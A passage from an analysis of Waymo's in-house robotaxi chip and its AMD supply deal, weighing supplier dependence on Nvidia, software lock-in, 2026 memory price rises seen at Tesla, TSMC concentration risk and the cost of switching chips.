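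Better driving is therefore a more convincing reason for the ASIC. According to TechRepublic, designing its own chip lets Waymo tune latency, power consumption, redundancy and sensor processing. Waymo's engineers develop the sensors, neural networks and chip together, so they can adapt each to the others. For example, the image processor's method for avoiding false colours would be of little use if a bought-in chip handled false colours in its own way and passed on only the finished picture.

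Space and power also matter. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) finds the chip impressive because so much computing power has to fit in a car's trunk and run off the car's battery. A chip that uses less power extends the car's range and needs less cooling, though it saves little money on electricity.

An in-house chip also gives Waymo control over its schedule. A supplier can stop making a chip, raise its price or change the next version to suit a bigger customer. Waymo can keep ordering its own ASIC for as long as TSMC runs the manufacturing process, and competitors can't buy it.

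The Next Web also suggests a political reason. Zeekr builds the Ojai van in China while US authorities are tightening rules on Chinese vehicle hardware, and designing the computer in-house is one response to those rules. Neither company has given this reason for the chip. It is a weak reason to design an ASIC, because a computer bought from AMD or Nvidia would be just as American.

### Does AMD make Waymo less dependent on Nvidia?

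It is tempting to see the AMD agreement as a way for Waymo to depend less on Nvidia. That argument has three premises:

1. AMD's parts will replace Nvidia's parts in Waymo's cars.
2. The two companies' parts are interchangeable, so Waymo can switch when it needs to.
3. Supply is a real constraint, so a second supplier is valuable.

There is no public evidence for the first premise. AMD and Nvidia were both on the August list, and the only AMD products the companies have specified since then are x86 processors. Those are CPUs, which don't replace the GPUs Nvidia is best known for. If a 16-core AMD processor ran at 4 gigahertz and each core completed two 512-bit vector instructions per cycle, it could perform about 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second (16 TOPS). Thor is rated at up to 1,000 TOPS, about 60 times as many. Roughly matching that rating would take sixty such processors, which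 would use 2.7 kilowatts at 45 watts each.

AMD's chips could still replace something from Nvidia. If Waymo uses a chip like Thor to coordinate its computer, an AMD processor could take over from that chip's Arm cores. AMD could in principle supply GPUs too. But if AMD is replacing another supplier, Intel is the more natural candidate, because it supplied x86 CPUs for Waymo's minivans and an AMD processor can run most of the same compiled programs.

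The second premise is false for GPUs, at least in the short term. Many companies write their GPU software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and programs compiled with it don't run directly on AMD's GPUs. AMD offers tools that convert much of the code, but engineers would still have to retune the parts where speed matters and check that the neural networks' results hadn't changed. Moving from an Intel CPU to an AMD one is much easier, though the two can differ in cache sizes, vector instructions and timing.

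### The memory shortage

The third premise is partly true, but the best evidence from 2026 concerns memory. On 22 November Musk wrote that memory and storage prices had doubled AI4's cost, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026). If he is right about the cause, memory and storage must now make up at least half of AI4's cost, because the increase equals the entire former cost.

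Tesla designs its own chips but still has to buy memory, so this increase affected it too. 박 (2026), in *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*, reports that Tesla has also cut AI6's planned memory from 216 gigabytes to 144. It halved the planned memory of AI5 from 144 gigabytes to 72, then settled on 96. According to the article, demand from AI servers has also made low-power memory scarce for phones, cars and robots.

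Waymo presumably faces the same prices. Buying from both Micron and Samsung would help if one of them had a production problem, but not when all memory makers can sell everything they make to data centres. The AMD agreement would not help either, since AMD processors also need memory. A shortage might even be a reason not to mix chips from several suppliers, if each chip needs its own memory and some of that memory sits unused.

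None of these reports describes a shortage of processors for cars. If there were one, buying from AMD might not help much, because AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC to make their chips, as Waymo does for its ASIC. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan could interrupt all three supplies at once.

A second supplier would be useful in a milder shortage. AMD and Nvidia each reserve their own share of TSMC's production, and Nvidia might give its share to data-centre customers, who spend far more than Waymo. Waymo could then turn to AMD for any part that both companies could supply. But AMD also has large data-centre customers and might put them ahead of Waymo too.

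Tesla is trying to spread this risk by using several factories. Faisal reports that TSMC in Arizona and Samsung are expected to produce AI5, and that Tesla has a $16.5 billion manufacturing agreement with Samsung. Tesla is also talking to Intel about making future chips in case Terafab, the chip-factory venture linked to Tesla and SpaceX, falls behind schedule. Using several manufacturers can also be expensive, because each has its own design rules and engineers have to lay out the chip again for each process and test each version.

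### What it costs to change supplier

Once Waymo has tuned its software and tested its hardware, even a better or cheaper chip may not be worth switching to. Engineers would have to design a new circuit board, repeat the heat and vibration tests, measure the rare slow cycles again, check what the car does when a chip fails and rerun many simulated drives.

The break-even formula also applies to this decision. In an invented example, 60 engineers spend a year on the change at $400,000 each, and tests cost another $6 million, for a total of $30 million. If the new chip saves $500 per vehicle, Waymo needs 60,000 vehicles to recover the cost. Spread across a fleet of today's size, the $30 million would be about $6,700 per vehicle.

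Waymo can avoid much of this cost by changing supplier when it designs a new generation of the computer, since it has to do most of the testing anyway. That would be a natural time to bring in AMD's processors, if they aren't in the cars already. Using two suppliers for the same part in one generation costs more, because engineers have to test every software update on both versions.

The high cost of switching also gives a supplier some power over Waymo. AMD has to compete for the first order, but once Waymo has chosen its chip, AMD could raise the price of a later batch by up to the cost of switching before Waymo would be better off leaving. A long contract with fixed prices would limit such increases, which is one possible reason for a multiyear agreement. The companies have not disclosed whether theirs fixes any prices.

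Waymo has another reason to be careful with Nvidia, even if it can buy all the chips it wants. Nvidia sells driving software to companies such as Bolt, so a Waymo supplier is helping potential competitors build robotaxis. AMD sells processors to Kodiak but doesn't offer a complete driving system like Nvidia's Alpamayo. By buying its CPUs separately, Waymo can keep them when it changes its GPUs, instead of accepting whatever combination Nvidia puts on one chip.

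The ASIC probably reduces Waymo's need for Nvidia more than the AMD agreement does, because it runs neural networks that would otherwise need GPUs. Waymo hasn't published how many GPUs the computer still contains or which company makes them, so outsiders can't tell how much that need has fallen.
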